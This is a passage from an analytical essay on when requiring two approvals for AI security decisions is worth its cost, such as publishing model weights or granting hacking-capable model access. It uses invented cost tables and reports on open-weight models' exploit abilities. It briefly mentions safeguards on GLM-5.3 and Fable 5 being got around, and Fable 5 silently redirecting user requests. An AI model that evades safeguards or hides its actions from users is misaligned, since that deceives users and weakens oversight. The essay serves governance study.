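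The principle leaves open who the owner is. The security technologist Bruce Schneier says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* that whoever releases an agent should answer for the harm it causes, as a dog's owner answers for a bite. In the power company's test, the owner seems to be the model's developer under Schneier's rule, but whoever ordered the test under the comparison with a commander. The parties should settle this in the contract before the test starts. The power company could name its head of operations as the owner of the decision to go ahead, while the security firm and the developer remain answerable for their own work.

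There is little experimental evidence for naming an owner. In the 2016 control-room experiment, people who felt solely responsible for the checks did more of them, but they were doing the checks themselves, whereas a head of operations would rely on others. The owner also needs enough power to justify the responsibility, because an owner who could not postpone or stop the test would only have been chosen to take the blame. The head of operations should be able to postpone the test, pay for another week of checks and stop the agent once it is running, but should not be able to overrule a reviewer who refuses.

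## When two approvals are worth their cost

Even when both reviewers do their work well, requiring a second approval adds delay, causes more false refusals and takes more of the reviewers' time. An organisation should require it when the expected reduction in harm outweighs these drawbacks.

### A rule and three examples

For any one request, a second approval is worthwhile if:

chance that the request is harmful × drop in the miss rate × harm if approved > delay + extra false refusals + reviewers' time

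In the earlier example, adding a second reviewer whose errors were correlated with the first's cut the share of harmful requests missed from 20% to 8%, or by 12 percentage points. It also raised the share of legitimate requests refused from 5% to about 8.6%, or by 3.6 points. The table applies these rates to three decisions, and all its other figures are invented. Each false refusal costs $100 million for the weights, $10,000 for the testing firm and $20 for the scan. The harm includes losses to everyone, not just to the organisation that decides.

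| | Publishing a model's weights | Giving a testing firm access | One scan by a running agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the request is harmful | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harm if approved | $5 billion | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $30 million | $2,400 | $0.60 |
| Delay | $5 million | $500 | $10 |
| Extra false refusals | $3.4 million | $360 | $0.70 |
| Reviewers' time | $0.2 million | $200 | $1.70 |
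| Total cost | $8.6 million | $1,060 | $12.40 |

For the weights, the second approval prevents about three and a half times as much harm as it costs, and for the testing firm a little over twice as much. For the scan, it costs about twenty times what it saves. A person needs at least a minute to look at anything, and an ordinary scan behind a firewall can't do enough damage to justify that minute. Over a test with 2,000 such actions, second approvals would cost about $25,000 and prevent $1,200 of damage. Having two people approve the test's scope once is much cheaper.

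An unusual action can still justify a second approval. With the same chance of harm, the scan would need one if it could cause more than about $1 million of damage. A command to a live breaker could easily cause that much, and it is also more likely to go wrong.

Whether an access application needs a second reviewer depends on the tier. In Anthropic's test of its safeguards, the model succeeded in 8% of trials with Defense Access and 68% with Red Team Access. If the $2 million figure for harm applies to Red Team Access, and harm falls in proportion to the success rate, a second reviewer for Defense Access would prevent only about $280 of harm per application, so one reviewer is enough.

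The result for the weights depends on the assumed 5% chance that the release is harmful. If the chance were 1%, the second approval would cost more than the $6 million of harm it would prevent. Nobody can estimate this chance accurately, so the calculation alone can't justify a second approver.

### Why require it

A developer that publishes a model's weights now can't act on evidence that arrives next month, whereas one that waits can still publish them then. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change. The calculation puts no value on keeping the decision open, so it understates the case for requiring a second approval before weights are published.

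Price won't do much to limit misuse either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The calculation also assumes honest reviewers. Suppose that one access application in 1,000 comes from an accomplice of the person reviewing it. A lone reviewer would approve all of these applications, while an honest second reviewer might stop 80% of them. This would prevent another $1,600 of expected harm per application reviewed (0.1% × 80% × $2 million), which is more than the second review costs.

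Commercial pressure might keep a company from adopting the rule voluntarily. If the company publishing the weights would bear only a tenth of the harm, the second approval would save it $3 million and cost it up to $8.6 million. A chief executive who considered only the company's interests would decide alone. Competition adds to the pressure because, as the Centre for Future Generations points out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A requirement that covered every developer would remove the advantage of skipping the review, at least in the countries that enforced it.

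Public legitimacy is a reason to choose an outsider as the second approver. The people whose computers a model might attack have no say in its release, and a regulator or judge can represent them in a way that another employee cannot. This argument has less evidence behind it than the others, and it depends on the outsider publishing criteria and reasons, which does not happen under the classified American framework.

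### Time lost by defenders

Delay can leave flaws unrepaired. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes. If a second reviewer had delayed Mozilla's access by a month, those flaws would probably have stayed in Firefox for another month.

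Attackers can use a patch to build an exploit, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 also built working exploits from Firefox patches that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, at a cost of roughly $1,000.

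These findings are a good reason not to put every request through the same slow procedure. Mozilla received Mythos Preview while the public was still waiting for it, so a cautious general release need not delay established defenders. A developer could let one reviewer give a known software maker temporary defensive access on the day it applies, and have a second reviewer confirm or withdraw that access within a week. The rule supports this because a second approval beforehand is no longer worthwhile if two days of waiting cost the software maker $20,000 instead of $500.

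Some defensive actions can't wait for even one person's approval. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. In its scenario, people set the limits in advance and audit the logs afterwards. The system may cut off part of a network or block outside traffic by itself, but it needs human authorisation before it operates physical switches or changes the logic of the protective relays.

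Two people could approve those limits without slowing the defence. At least one should know the neighbouring networks, because Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that automatic blocking can disrupt other operators, including some abroad, before anyone has told them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight objection

A criminal whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses can download an open-weight model instead. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. It promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November, and it did.

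Moonshot had first tried to make the model worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training. The company traced the increase to security material in the training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

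Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that succeeds about four times out of five is still a capable attacker. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the public gained a much stronger hacking tool despite the removal.

Moonshot defends K3.1 Pro by arguing that others had already gone further. It says the model trails closed models that had been public for at least three months, and in Moonshot's test DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security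 review.

An outside approver might well have accepted this argument, since blocking K3.1 Pro would have achieved little while a stronger open model was available. But if every developer is allowed to match the previous release, the accepted level of danger can keep rising without anyone deciding that it should. Moonshot chose the standard, ran the test and made the decision. A second approver could at least have asked why 81% was low enough. The Chinese government proposed export controls on AI hacking tools in October, and it might one day be that approver if it applied them to open weights.

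The wider objection is that second approvals for closed models are pointless when open models are nearly as good. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic compared Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April, with GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Judging by that test, the restriction gave defenders about four months before a comparable open model was released.

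Other open models were further behind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British government evaluation in July, in which Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

A second approval prevents only the harm that a refused applicant could not do with an open model, so its value falls as open models improve. In the access example, the second approval costs $1,060 and prevents $2,400 of harm, so it stops being worthwhile if open models would let refused applicants do more than about 56% of that harm. A developer should apply the second review to its most capable models and drop it as open models catch up. Open models do much less to weaken the case for reviewing the weights of a new model that would be the best available to attackers.

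### Power over who gets access

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and American agencies. Officials who can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to discipline a company they dislike. Countries that depend on American models may lose access to them overnight, as they did in June, and turn to Chinese models.

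The Stimson Center would put more effort into resilience, including repairing flaws faster and detecting intruders by their behaviour. It criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut the American civilian cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million in 2027. It still concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Dual authorisation makes this concentration of power harder to use for favouring friends but easier to use for excluding rivals. If a company and a government agency must both approve access, either can block it alone. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to someone else would reduce the risk of unfair exclusion. An expiry date would help too, because officials would have to justify the restriction again once open models had caught up.

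Resilience doesn't remove the need for these decisions. A small water utility may take months to repair its systems, and publishing a dangerous model during those months would expose it to attack. But the Stimson Center is right that the time gained by delaying publication is useful only if someone pays for the repairs.

### False confidence

A second signature can tempt executives to take more risks, as the backup seal on Challenger did. The rule lets them check whether the second signature deserves that trust. To cover its cost, the second review has to lower the miss rate by at least 5.3 percentage points in the access example and about 3.4 points in the weights example. If both reviewers rely on the same summary, the drop may be close to zero, and the organisation would be spending money on reassurance with little added protection.

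A developer with many applications can measure the drop by giving both reviewers the same seeded requests. About 180 requests would be enough to distinguish a 12-point drop from a 5.3-point one, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. The two-approval requirement could expire after two years unless the results justified keeping it. Releases are too rare to measure this way, so a board should at least not accept a second signature as evidence that a model is safe.

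### Other ways to control the same risks

Organisations can use other controls instead of, or alongside, a second approver. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each control deals with the four threats that second approvers are meant to stop.

| Control | Dishonest insider | Honest mistake | Pressure | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen second approver | Good, if independent | Good, if they check the facts | Fair, if refusing costs them nothing | Good, if they ring the requester |
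| One accountable decision-maker | None, if they are the insider | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Fixed waiting period | Fair, if others can see the request | Fair | Good, if nobody can shorten it | Good, if the account's owner gets an alert |
| Staged release | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Automated blocking | Fair | Good | Good, if nobody can easily turn it off | Fair |
| Monitoring with fast revocation | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
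| Review after the event | Fair, as a deterrent | Fair, for later cases | Poor | Poor |

Having one accountable decision-maker takes the least effort, and that person can't leave the checking to a colleague. This arrangement suits decisions that are frequent and easy to reverse, such as those about Defense Access. It doesn't protect against a dishonest decision-maker or a stolen account.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. A waiting period gives people time to find a problem but doesn't give anyone the power to act on it. Anthropic later found fairly simple ways around the model's safeguards, so Z.ai's wait either didn't reveal this weakness or didn't stop the release. A second approver who worked during such a wait would add no further delay, which in the weights example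 would reduce the extra cost of the approval from $8.6 million to $3.6 million.

Staged release limits the damage from a mistake by starting with a few users. The Centre for Future Generations proposes making models more open only as developers demonstrate that this is safe. The early stages can supply evidence for the later ones, but if the last stage involves publishing the weights, it can't be reversed and still needs its own approval.

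Automated blocking is the best of these controls for an agent's scans because it takes few enough resources to apply to every request. Anthropic used a form of it in Fable 5, which passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon alerted the White House to a way around the safeguards three days after the launch. Blocking can also frustrate honest users without their knowing why. Fable 5 at first didn't notify users when it redirected requests that seemed intended to help copy the model's abilities, and Anthropic apologised and made those redirections visible.

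For a hosted model, monitoring can partly replace a second reviewer. If monitoring halved the damage a dishonest testing firm could do, the second approval in the access example would prevent $1,200 of harm, barely more than its cost of $1,060.

Review after the event suits actions that happen too fast for people to follow. An auditor who spent a minute on each of 50 actions from the 2,000-action test would cost about $83, while second approvals for all 2,000 would cost $25,000. The audit wouldn't undo any damage, but if the auditor found actions that the approvers would have refused, the approvers could narrow the scope before the next test.
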